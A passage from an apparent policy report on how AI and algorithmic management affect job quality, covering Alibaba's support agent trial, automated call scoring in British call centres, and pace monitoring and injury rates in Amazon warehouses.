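The second experiment changed the job more. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed 647 Taobao support workers in August 2024. An AI agent began handling chats about standard problems on its own for 302 of them, chosen at random. These workers supervised the agent's chats, took over when necessary, and handled all other chats as before. Standard problems made up only about 6% of chats in the study.

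The researchers matched each type of chat the AI agent handled with similar chats that humans had handled from the start. The AI agent's chats were about a sixth shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower. A human eventually took over 65% of them. Sometimes the worker decided to step in, but more often monitoring software handed the chat over because the problem was too hard for the AI or the customer sounded frustrated.

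| What happened | Share of AI-run chats | Length | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Handover for a hard problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Handover for a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower |

(The paper gives the differences in length as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.)

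The handovers of frustrated customers reveal the most about job quality. These customers usually reached a worker only after a long, fruitless exchange with the software. Workers then replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other handovers, although they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up because they thought the conversation was beyond saving.

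Pay may also have mattered. Workers earned a fixed amount per chat, so they earned less per minute on a chat that took 50% longer. But Alibaba also paid them for chats that the AI finished alone.

The workers did slightly better in their other chats. They switched away from these chats less often, finished them about 2% faster and got ratings 0.09 points higher. The AI had taken over some of the typing, which left the workers more attention for customers who needed a person.

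### Do the remaining conversations get harder?

The invented call centre illustrates the worry that AI will leave humans with only the hard contacts. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists this as a change to watch for in Indian workplaces, along with burnout among staff who receive only the calls AI could not resolve. It also says that there is little Indian evidence on job quality.

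Alibaba's frustrated customers are the clearest sign that the worry is justified, because the AI's failures made their conversations worse before a human took over. But each worker received only about three such handovers in 17 days. The rest of the workload stayed much the same, so the experiment couldn't test a job with no easy chats left.

The American study suggests the opposite. Its assistant helped with conversations rather than filtering them, so agents kept their easy chats and got help with the hard ones. Chats about the most common problems became roughly 10% shorter, and chats about fairly rare ones 14% shorter. Customers' tone also improved. Employers therefore have a reason to start with an assistant if they want AI to save labour without draining their staff.

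The evidence so far suggests that contacts get harder for workers when AI filters them first, though nobody has shown how much this harms workers over several years. Better AI could make contacts easier by failing less often and frustrating fewer customers, but it could also make them harder by handling more of the moderately difficult cases and leaving humans with the hardest. Employers could find out by recording how difficult each contact is and how much time workers have between contacts. Some already have software that scores every call, but a score of the worker's performance doesn't measure what the customer was like.

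### Why the same tool can split a workforce

Nan Jia and co-authors found in an experiment at a telemarketing company that harder work isn't always worse work. An AI chatbot handled the scripted opening of each sales call and passed on only the people who seemed seriously interested. Human staff then tried to sell them a credit card. According to Temple University (2025), where one of the researchers works, the team randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers either to this arrangement or to humans who did the whole call. The 40 sales staff came from the top and bottom tiers of skill.

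Staff with AI help answered 2.33 times as many of the questions that the chatbot wasn't trained to answer, and sales nearly doubled. Skilled staff got most of the benefit. Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* reports on interviews with 28 of the workers. Skilled staff described higher morale and used the more demanding conversations to invent new sales scripts, while beginners felt overwhelmed. Xueming Luo, one of the researchers, told Temple University (2025) that less skilled workers felt the AI saved them time but could not deal with customers who pushed back.

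The chatbot had removed the task of reading out a script for everyone. Skilled sellers had found it dull, and it took time away from persuading people. For beginners, it was probably the part of the job that was easy to do well, and a rest between difficult conversations. Without it, both groups faced higher demands, but only the skilled sellers had the resources to meet them. Karasek would have called the skilled sellers' job active and the beginners' job high-strain.

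The assistants at Alibaba and the American software company had nearly the opposite effect, because they supplied knowledge that beginners lacked and experts already had. So beginners tend to gain most when AI supplies expertise, while experienced staff tend to gain most when it removes routine work and leaves the part that needs expertise.

A company-wide average would hide this split, and asking staff whether they approve of the technology might miss it too. *Unleashing Employee Creativity*, a summary of the same research, reports that both groups strongly supported the company's decision to adopt AI, even though the less skilled workers felt more stress. They may have valued the time it saved, or thought a company with better sales would keep them on.

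Employers can address this because they decide who handles which conversations. A telemarketing firm could let beginners keep making some of the scripted openings until they are ready for harder calls, and give them an assistant that suggests answers to common objections. The firm would lose some of the time the chatbot saves, but it could still train the skilled sellers it will need later.

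## Software that scores every call in British call centres

AI can help call centre agents during a conversation and grade them on it afterwards. Automated call scoring, a form of algorithmic management, uses software to analyse a recording of each call and give the agent a mark. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) cites an industry estimate that call centres employ more than 4% of the UK's working population.

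### From a recording to a bonus

Scoring usually takes five steps.

1. The telephone system records the call.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text.
3. Other software scores the call. Compliance scoring checks whether the agent did what the rules require, such as confirming the customer's identity. Sentiment analysis estimates the speakers' emotions from their words and, in some products, from tone of voice and speaking pace.
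4. A dashboard shows managers the scores and flags calls that may need attention.
5. Managers use the scores to coach the agent, set a bonus or start disciplinary action.

An early error can affect the final score. If the software transcribes an agent's speech badly because of her accent and leaves out a warning she gave the customer, she may fail the call for something she did correctly.

Co-op Legal Services advises people on wills and probate, and many of its callers have recently lost a relative. It recently adopted a system of this kind. Rose (2026) reports in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* that the software, from OpenAI, assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. It produces a percentage score and sends managers pass and fail results, which they use to analyse staff performance.

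Without software that scores every call, a supervisor listens to a small sample. Suppose an agent handles 90% of her 800 monthly calls well, and her supervisor picks five at random. There is a 59% chance that all five are good and an 8% chance that two or more are poor, which would make a competent agent look careless. Scoring all 800 calls removes this luck.

But the software can introduce a more persistent error. If it correctly fails the 80 poor calls but also fails one in twenty of the good ones, another 36 of the agent's calls fail every month, and her pass rate drops from 90% to 85.5%. This error doesn't even out over a year, as bad luck in a sample tends to. The software also applies it to everyone who speaks as she does. A supervisor can be prejudiced against an accent too, but an agent may get a different supervisor next year.

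### Which controls are new?

Much of this would have been familiar to a call-centre worker in 2000. Corporate Watch's *Magazine Issue 11 Summer 2000* (2000), a campaigning publication, described employers taping and analysing calls and recording every break. A year earlier, Taylor and Bain's *An assembly line in the head* (1999) had given researchers their best-known image of the job. Software set the pace by sending agents one call after another, so they felt the pressure of a production line without seeing one.

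Sue Fernie and David Metcalf of the London School of Economics compared the call centre to a panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They argued that electronic monitoring had made supervisors' power perfect. Bain and Taylor disagreed in *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?* (2000), citing how staff at a telecoms call centre resisted the monitoring.

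Workers still find ways around monitoring. Dencik and her co-authors interviewed 34 call-centre workers in 2022 and early 2023, 22 in the UK and 12 in Greece. Staff at BT, the British telecoms company, turned their computers' cameras away. A worker in Greece described colleagues putting heavy objects on their keyboards to look busy. These tricks work against a camera or an activity tracker, but agents can't hide a conversation from software that scores it, so they can only learn what earns marks. Another worker in Greece said that instead of helping the caller, "you are meant to please the system".

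| Control | Around 2000 | In the 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Employers tape calls | Many employers record constantly |
| Time | Software times calls and breaks | The same, often with more targets |
| Quality of the call | A supervisor judges a sample | Software can score every call |
| Tone of voice | A supervisor's impression | Some software produces a score |
| Advice to the agent | A supervisor gives it after the call | Some software gives it during the call |

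Call centres were therefore already recording and timing calls, but employers can now assess the content of every call without anyone listening to it. One of the Co-op's staff told The Guardian that this is "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". Under the old system most poor calls went unnoticed, which gave agents some leeway on a bad afternoon.

### What Pannini and Benassi found

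The main recent evidence on how British workers experience scoring comes from *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026), by Elisa Pannini of the University of Greenwich and Chiara Benassi of the University of Bologna. They surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. The research covers telecoms and finance. The article gives few details of how they recruited people, so it is hard to judge how well the respondents represent the industry. Union representatives also tend to hear more from members with problems than from those without.

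In the survey, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording. Pannini and Benassi say that this typically includes sentiment analysis, but not that it always does, so the share of agents whose every call receives a score may be well below 81.3%.

Some workers reported that their scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and software suppliers usually told them that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this. They suspected that it also scores tone, and may penalise some accents and disadvantage neurodivergent staff.

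The study did not test these suspicions. Scores may drop because the software is wrong, but they may also drop because it finds real mistakes that supervisors missed when they heard only a few calls. An agent who cannot see the criteria cannot tell which explanation is right or what to do differently. An employer could check fairly cheaply whether accent affects scores by having people with different accents read the same script and comparing their results.

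The representatives also said that sentiment-related measures can change variable pay, the part of earnings that depends on performance, by up to 40%. This is a maximum they reported, not an average from payroll records. For someone who earns £25,000 a year, £2,500 of it variable, a 40% cut in variable pay is £1,000, or 4% of total pay. The effect is much greater where bonuses are larger. In the American study of an AI assistant, bonuses made up an estimated 20–40% of support agents' take-home pay, so the same cut would reduce it by 8–16%.

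### When workers can challenge a score

Agents in some of the call centres can ask a manager to review a call that the software marked down, but agents in others find this hard to arrange. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct them.

A review probably helps, because a manager can listen to the call and hear whether the agent gave the warning. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the review itself, because employers that allow appeals may also have kinder managers, stronger unions or lower targets.

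Interviews by Dencik and colleagues support this caution. Workers often blamed their managers more than the technology, and one at BT said that it "really comes down to management styles". Some managers ignored a break that ran a minute over, while others used the data to push people out. A manager who can correct scores can therefore protect favourites. A formal right to a review, with written reasons, depends less on who the manager is.

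Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found a similar contrast in how employers used automated call assessment. Workers could take the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest when employers used it only for coaching. But when it fed directly into performance evaluations, the context of the call tended to get lost, and the evaluations seemed arbitrary.

Workers may be able to contest a score without having a say in whether their employer uses the software. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt it. Many managers had a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, so they would have struggled to explain it to staff. The EU will require human oversight of such systems from December 2027, while the UK has no law specific to AI.

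*CWU and AI* (Cantwell-Corn, 2026) describes a draft model agreement from the Communication Workers Union, which represents British telecoms staff. Under the draft, a committee with equal numbers of union and employer representatives would have to approve any high-risk AI system before the employer bought or used it. Reviewers asked what would happen if the committee could not agree. An employer could reasonably worry that a deadlock would delay software it needs to meet its legal duties. A right to have individual scores reviewed is a smaller demand, and managers could introduce it without giving up control over what they buy.

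### Monitoring and stress in North America

Researchers in North America have studied the link between monitoring and stress for longer. In December 2017, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an American union separate from the British CWU, emailed a questionnaire to its call-centre members. Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) analysed 2,100 replies in *Making call center jobs better*, and 77% of respondents reported high or very high stress. About 70% felt that managers used monitoring data mainly for discipline, and about 30% agreed that it helped them develop their skills.

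The replies came from only about 5% of the workforce at the main employers, and stressed workers may have been keener to answer, so the overall level of stress is uncertain. Comparisons between respondents are more useful. Stress was highest among those who reported heavy electronic monitoring, frequent discipline, and targets they thought unreasonable. It was higher among workers whose variable pay depended on their own performance and lower where it depended on the team's. These are correlations, but they suggest that a call score does more harm when it affects an individual bonus.

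Doellgast and O'Brady also found large differences between employers. About a third of workers reported very high stress at the two least stressful companies, compared with over 60% at most of the others. The company with the lowest stress trained people better and relied less on discipline. They also review a 1989 study in which John Chalykoff and Thomas Kochan found that call-centre staff were more satisfied with monitoring, and with their jobs, when the criteria were clear and the feedback was constructive. The British representatives say their members lack clear criteria.

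Unions can influence how managers use the data. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) combined 1,894 survey responses with interviews across sixteen union bargaining units. They concluded that effective union action can reduce emotional exhaustion by making monitoring fairer and directing it towards workers' development.

In 2023, after AI tools had become common, the CWA repeated the survey with Cornell and McMaster universities, and nearly 3,000 members replied. Salaam, in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, told US senators on the union's behalf that most respondents thought automated feedback made their stress worse. Tools that helped agents find information raised job satisfaction, which fits the evidence on AI assistants. The union has an interest in limiting surveillance, but it would have had little reason to report the rise in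 satisfaction if it were campaigning against AI in general.

Recording every call can also weaken job security. In Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*, O'Brady explains that a union could once defend a member over a bad call by pointing to their good record over the year. Now a manager who wants to dismiss someone can search AI-written transcripts for every error. The hypothetical agent who handles 90% of her calls well would still have 80 poor ones on file each month.

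### Why employers want every call scored

Sampling calls is a poor way for a supervisor to find rare but serious mistakes. If an agent takes 800 calls a month and gives dangerously wrong advice in two of them, a supervisor who listens to five of her calls each month would hear such advice about once every seven years. For a firm that advises bereaved families on probate, this is a strong argument for checking every call.

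Co-op Legal Services told Rose that reviewing all conversations keeps standards consistent, shows where staff need coaching, and helps it meet its duties to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The company has received no formal complaints about the system, and a recent staff survey contained no negative mention of it. This is weak reassurance, because the system was about two months old when workers spoke to The Guardian, and they spoke anonymously. The company also uses the scores to increase sales, according to bdnews24's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report.

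The technology can also save staff work. Microsoft, which supplies the insurer L&G, says its software writes up calls, giving L&G's staff more time to listen to customers. The same system can analyse customers' tone.

Employers could keep most of these benefits without linking scores to pay. To find a customer who received wrong advice, an employer has to check calls but doesn't have to rank agents. O'Brady's team studied German and Italian workplaces that are allowed to monitor only teams, and he says managers there often agree with the rule. But team figures don't show which agent needs training. An employer could solve this by letting a coach see individual results and keeping those results out of bonus and disciplinary decisions.

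### Four figures an employer could publish

The Co-op says its tool is "not a decision-maker". That is formally true wherever a manager signs off the result, but if managers never change a score, the software decides in practice. The table gives four figures that would help outsiders judge such a claim, calculated for an invented call centre that takes 40,000 calls a month.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
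|---|---|---|
| Share of work scored | Calls scored by software ÷ all calls | 38,000 of 40,000 (95%) |
| Error rate on appeal | Scores changed ÷ scores reviewed at a worker's request | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Share of pay tied to the score | Most a worker can lose through the score ÷ total pay | £1,000 of £25,000 (4%) |
| Time to human review | Median time from request to a manager's decision | 9 working days |

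The share of work scored needs a precise definition, because broad questions about monitoring can give very different answers from narrower ones. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% of American workers had experienced some form of electronic monitoring, but only 37% had experienced monitoring of their productivity. A call centre should also state whether it scores tone or only compliance.

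Workers challenge the scores that look most mistaken, so a 60% error rate on appeal does not mean that 60% of all scores are wrong. A low number of appeals does not prove that the scores are accurate either, because workers who know little about how they are monitored are unlikely to know that they can appeal. In a 2024 survey of telecoms and finance members, the CWU's *T&FS* found that 87% did not know what data their employer collected about them, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

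Employers should therefore also check a random sample of failed calls. If the software failed 2,000 calls in the month and a reviewer found that 30 out of a sample of 200 were wrongly failed, about 300 of the 2,000 would be wrong. Appeals corrected 60, so about 240 mistakes would still count against the agents. Publishing this error rate separately for staff with different accents, or for neurodivergent staff who agree to take part, would test the representatives' suspicions.

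Review times matter most in relation to the payroll calendar. If the company calculates bonuses on the last day of the month, an agent who appeals on the 25th and waits nine working days will win too late to change that month's bonus, unless the company later pays her the difference.

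## Pace, monitoring and injuries in Amazon warehouses

Many warehouses use software to measure how fast workers move. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case, because large US warehouses report their injuries for each site and because the company and its critics have argued over the figures for years.

Amazon would look like a success if we counted only jobs. The company says that its operations workforce has more than doubled since 2019, to over a million people worldwide, and that regular full-time staff earn an average base wage of more than $23 an hour. It added more robots to its warehouses during the same years.

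### How the scanner sets the pace

In a fulfilment centre, which stores goods until customers order them, stowers put items into storage, pickers take them out and packers box them. Workers scan items as they go, so managers can see how many each person has handled and how quickly. The fullest account of how managers use this information is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and studied documents from workers and Amazon. They describe three main measures.

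| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Items handled per hour | Up to 450 for pickers at robotic sites |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | A target of 13 for one worker, 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Minutes logged off or inactive without a reason the company accepts | A written warning for 34 minutes |

Some workers on an envelope-sealing machine reported a target of 600 packages an hour. That is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

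Takt time is an average over the whole shift, so toilet trips and machine faults raise it. With a target of 13 seconds, a worker can make up for a ten-minute toilet trip fairly easily over nine hours of work, by averaging 12.8 seconds on the other scans. To catch up within the same hour, he would need to average 10.8 seconds. Faster work afterwards doesn't remove idle time from the record, however. One worker with 48 idle minutes told a manager that they came from several toilet trips. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and the worker got a written warning for the other 34.

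Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its published reply to the committee, it says it asks only for what the vast majority of a team already achieves. It also told the committee that it compares workers each week with others who do the same job at the same site, that only the slowest 5% may face discipline, and that few lose their jobs. In 2020, the system warned workers in the slowest 5% only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less. It is unclear whether this condition still applies.

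A standard based on what colleagues achieve adjusts for local conditions, such as an old conveyor belt that slows everyone down, but it has no upper limit. If every picker speeds up by 10%, there is still a slowest 5%, and its members must work faster than before to leave it. Workers could lower the standard by all slowing down, but anyone who slows down alone risks a warning.

### From walking to standing

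In a traditional fulfilment centre, pickers walk between shelves. At a robotic site, robots carry storage units to a worker who stands at a station, takes out an item, turns and puts it in a bin. The next unit often arrives immediately. One worker told the committee that he turns his neck 1,600 to 2,000 times a day.

The robots remove long walks and much of the heavy lifting. They probably also remove some rest, since pickers don't use their arms and back in the same way while walking to the next shelf. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), people at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to the older warehouses. But they also described more repetition and, in some cases, two to three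 times as many picks per hour, and some reported burnout.

In the demand-control model's terms, the robots lowered one demand and raised another, and gave workers no more control over the pace.

### Injuries per 100 workers

US employers have to record a work injury if it needs more than first aid, or if it leads to days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Large warehouses send these records to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, which publishes them. The standard measure is the recordable injury rate:

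rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate formula uses 200,000 because that is how many hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A hypothetical warehouse with 104 injuries in 3.2 million hours has a rate of 104 × 200,000 ÷ 3,200,000 = 6.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers. A smaller one with 60 injuries in 1.2 million hours has fewer injuries but a higher rate, 10.0, so it is more dangerous to work in.

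The number of injuries can also rise while the rate per hour worked falls. Amazon says its worldwide injury rate has fallen by 43% since 2019. If hours worked more than doubled, as the workforce did, the number of injuries rose by at least 14%.

The committee calculated Amazon's US warehouse rate from the OSHA filings. Amazon prefers to compare itself with the Bureau of Labor Statistics average for large warehouses.

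| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 staff, including Amazon's |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon emphasises that its US injury rate fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023. The committee objects that 2019 was unusually bad, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025), from a coalition of labour unions, starts from 2020 instead and finds that the rate fell by only about 10% by 2024, from 6.6 to 6.0. For 2024, Amazon reported that its worldwide rate had improved by 34% over five years.

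Neither starting point is neutral. The injury rate was unusually low in the unions' base year, perhaps because Amazon stopped disciplining people for slow work for part of 2020, during the pandemic. Measured from 2017, when the committee's figures imply a rate of about 7.3, the rate had fallen 10% by 2023.

### Which warehouses to compare

In 2023 the average injury rate for all US warehouses was 4.8, and Amazon's was 36% higher. (The committee calculated 31% from the OSHA filings.) Compared with large warehouses only, Amazon's rate was 21% higher. Amazon defends this comparison by saying that the buildings it includes have an average of 1,400 employees. The committee replies that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000. Both figures can be right, because a few very large sites raise the average.

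The bigger problem with Amazon's benchmark is that the company employs nearly 80% of workers in warehouses of that size, so it is largely comparing itself with itself. When the committee took Amazon out of the industry figures, the company's injury rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. This comparison is a better test of whether Amazon is more dangerous than its rivals, although it mixes sites of different sizes. In delivery work, Amazon's 2023 rate was 6.3, below the industry average of 9.7.

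Amazon says the injury rate at its US warehouses fell by 16% in 2025 and was 39% lower than in 2019. The company put its 2019 peak at 8.7, according to The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025), so the 2025 rate would be roughly 5.3. Some of the improvement may reflect a wider trend. US private employers reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026).

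Amazon also publishes a lost-time rate, which covers only injuries that keep someone off work. The rate in its US warehouses was 79% lower in 2025 than in 2019, though it did not improve during 2025. The rate excludes injured workers whom Amazon moves to lighter tasks. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, found 5.1 such cases per 100 employees at Amazon and 1.6 at other warehouses, according to The Nation (2024). An Amazon representative called the categories "subjective" and said competitors report under different codes.

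An employer that gives an injured picker lighter work instead of sending her home lowers its lost-time injury rate without preventing an injury. The lighter work may still be better for her if she recovers on full pay.

All these figures depend on what employers record. The committee suspects that first-aid staff at Amazon's sites delay referrals to doctors, which would keep some injuries out of the filings. Amazon denies this. It says employees can seek outside care whenever they want, and that an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

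### Robots and two kinds of injury

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran also compared injuries at robotic and traditional sites. Their data cover more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They counted an injury as severe if it caused someone to miss work, as broken bones and bad falls often do. Less severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no time off.

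Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe kind. The increase was largest at busy times such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

A single injury total could hide both changes. The next table applies the two percentages to an invented warehouse.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Traditional | Robotic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5.0 | 3.0 |
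| Less severe | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Total | 7.6 | 7.6 |

The change in total injuries depends on the starting mix of severe and less severe ones. The total would fall from 8.0 to 7.1 in a warehouse that started with 6 severe and 2 less severe injuries, but rise from 8.0 to 10.7 in one that started with 3 and 5. A government that tracked only the total might conclude that robots do nothing, protect workers or harm them, depending on which warehouses it looked at.

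Fewer broken bones are a large benefit, and many workers would accept more sprains in exchange. But repetitive strain can become chronic, and a lost-time injury rate excludes most of it, so the robots would look like a complete success if that rate were the only measure.

The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. First, whether an injury counts as severe depends partly on how managers respond to it. If managers at robotic sites are more willing to offer lighter duties, the same sore shoulder would count as severe at a traditional site and less severe at a robotic one. Second, Amazon tends to use robots in buildings that hold smaller items, so lighter goods could explain part of the drop in severe injuries.

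The data are also fairly old. Amazon has since introduced robots that lift and sort packages and move heavy carts, which could reduce strain as well as accidents. The company says its rate of musculoskeletal disorders, meaning injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and nerves, has fallen by 43% in six years. These disorders still account for more than half of its recordable injuries.

### Does the pace cause the injuries?

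Amazon's main argument against the committee is that its deliveries became faster over five years while its injury rate fell. It says the speed comes from storing products closer to customers, not from pushing people harder. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the argument. If delivery times do not depend on how fast pickers work, these trends are little evidence about whether faster pickers are more likely to get hurt.

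In 2020 an internal Amazon team called Project Soteria studied what happened when the company paused discipline for slow work and temporarily allowed unlimited unpaid time off. It concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. It also found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. The team asked to keep the pause while it continued its research, but senior managers refused. According to the team's August 2020 report, the managers wanted proposals that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery.

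Soteria's evidence is suggestive, but the pandemic changed many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one policy. Workers who get warnings may also be slow because they are already in pain. An Amazon economist later testified that the team had not properly accounted for such factors.

In 2022 a second team, Core AI, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon cites this analysis as a rebuttal of Soteria. But the analysis has the same problem, since injured workers slow down. The team acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and had no data on the rates managers expected. So it could not test whether a high target makes people rush and get hurt.

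The most useful internal evidence comes from a 2021 trial at a warehouse in Washington State. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift in a different job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders. Their average speed fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but had risen above its starting level by the end of the trial. This was only one short trial, but it suggests that an employer can reduce strain by varying the work, with little lasting loss of output. Amazon says it has introduced job rotation at some sites, but workers told the committee that managers apply it unevenly.

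A third project, Elderwand, proposed limiting pickers at robotic sites to 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour, to protect the lower back. Pickers averaged 2,398 picks a shift. The project estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%.

That estimate looks too optimistic. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is itself a 19.1% cut, so the project apparently assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. Elsewhere it estimated that every extra 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would reduce risk by only 3% to 4%. Amazon tried software that would make fast pickers take breaks and says it did not work. The committee responds that Amazon could have lowered the expected rate instead.

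Washington State's safety regulator accused Amazon of exposing workers to hazards. In July 2024, after six weeks of testimony, a Washington State judge ruled that the regulator had not shown the pace of work to be dangerous. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* notes that regulators appealed. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal. A ruling that the regulator failed to prove its case is weaker than a finding that the pace is safe.

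The evidence linking pace to injury is fairly strong for repetitive strain and weaker for injuries in general. Amazon could do much to settle the dispute by letting outside researchers follow the same workers over time, with data on their targets, actual speed and injuries.

### Can injury rates measure work intensity?

Busy seasons offer a rough test of how pace affects injuries, because orders increase while the building and equipment stay much the same. The Strategic Organizing Center found that injury levels at Amazon's warehouses rose by as much as 59% during peak periods in 2023. Hours worked also matter here. If the number of injuries rose by 59% while hours rose by 30%, for example, injuries per hour would have risen by about 22%. Some of that increase could come from new seasonal staff who do not yet know the job.

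One advantage of using injury rates to measure job quality is that employers already report them for each site. The rates vary widely between sites. An Amazon warehouse in Spokane, Washington, had 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, about four times the company's average. A large difference between sites that do similar jobs is a good reason to investigate the pace of work.

Injury rates are a late sign of work intensity because repetitive strain can take months to develop. They also leave out exhaustion, stress and anyone who quits before reporting a sore wrist. Injury rates are most useful alongside the number of repetitions per hour, which Amazon already measures.

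### What workers report

Surveys record some of the pain that employers' filings miss. Day (2023) reports that 69% of Amazon warehouse workers in a national survey by the University of Illinois Chicago had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion from the job, and 34% had done so three or more times. A worker who stays home with a sore back without telling her employer why will not appear in the OSHA filings. But people in pain may be more willing to answer such a survey.

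Workers also told the committee that being monitored was a strain. Managers sometimes ask about idle time days or weeks later, so one worker times every interruption on a watch and another writes them in a notebook. Several said they were afraid to go to the toilet. The committee's staff had asked workers to share their experiences, and Amazon points out that 135 people are a tiny fraction of its US workforce. But an internal Amazon report from 2020 also linked warnings for speed and errors to workers' "stress and fear of being terminated".

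Other workers are optimistic about the technology. Amazon cites a study it commissioned with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 60% of employees who work with robots and AI in nine countries expected them to improve productivity and safety, according to Context. This fits the posts from robotic warehouses, in which people welcomed the lighter physical work but complained about the targets.

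### Laws aimed at the pace of work

California's warehouse quota law took effect in 2022, and New York passed a similar one that year. Both require warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what quotas they must meet and what happens if they miss them. They also ban quotas that leave workers no time to take breaks, use the toilet or follow safety rules. The ban is the stronger measure, because a worker who knows her quota may still be unable to meet it safely.

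These laws are hard to apply when the employer says it has no quotas. A worker whose target depends on her colleagues' speed can't know in advance how fast she must work. California nevertheless fined Amazon nearly $6 million in 2024, which was less than two hours of profit at the company's 2023 rate.

There is little evidence that the laws have slowed the work or prevented injuries. New York passed a second law in 2024, aimed directly at warehouse injuries. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse with 6,000 staff in New York City, say little has changed. The foundation supports their union's campaign, so its account is not neutral. The Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026) announced a letter from labour and community groups to the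 state's labour department on 6 October. The department opened an investigation into JFK8 in early November.

Researchers could test the laws' effects with a difference-in-differences analysis of the OSHA filings, using warehouses in states that had no such law as the comparison group. Without that comparison, they could mistake Amazon's nationwide improvement for an effect of California's law.

In 2020, Washington State put fulfilment centres into their own category for workers' compensation insurance and charged them higher premiums to cover their higher costs. According to union testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, Amazon owned all the warehouses behind the increase, and the rest of the industry strongly supported the change. Higher premiums give a company a reason to prevent injuries, but also a reason to discourage claims. The company can choose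 how to prevent injuries, whether by slower targets, job rotation or better equipment.

In December 2023, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, partly for using three scanner indicators. One flagged items that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, another recorded pauses of one to ten minutes, and the third recorded longer pauses. The CNIL accepted that Amazon needs scanner data to run a warehouse, but held that such precise timing could make workers justify every short break. Amazon rejected the findings and said it needed the indicators for safety, quality and efficiency.

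That defence is strongest for the first indicator, which flags people who work too fast. Elderwand would have used similar data to make fast pickers rest. A ban on all precise timing would protect short breaks but make a maximum pace harder to enforce.

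## Work directed by software: what workers and managers report

Call centres and warehouses are extreme cases, so they can't show how often software manages people in ordinary jobs or whether it usually makes those jobs worse. Two large surveys have asked workers across Europe such questions, and a third has asked managers in six countries.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran the largest of the three, AIM-WORK. Between October 2024 and January 2025, interviewers called random mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries and spoke to 70,316 people of working age. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results, which cover employees.

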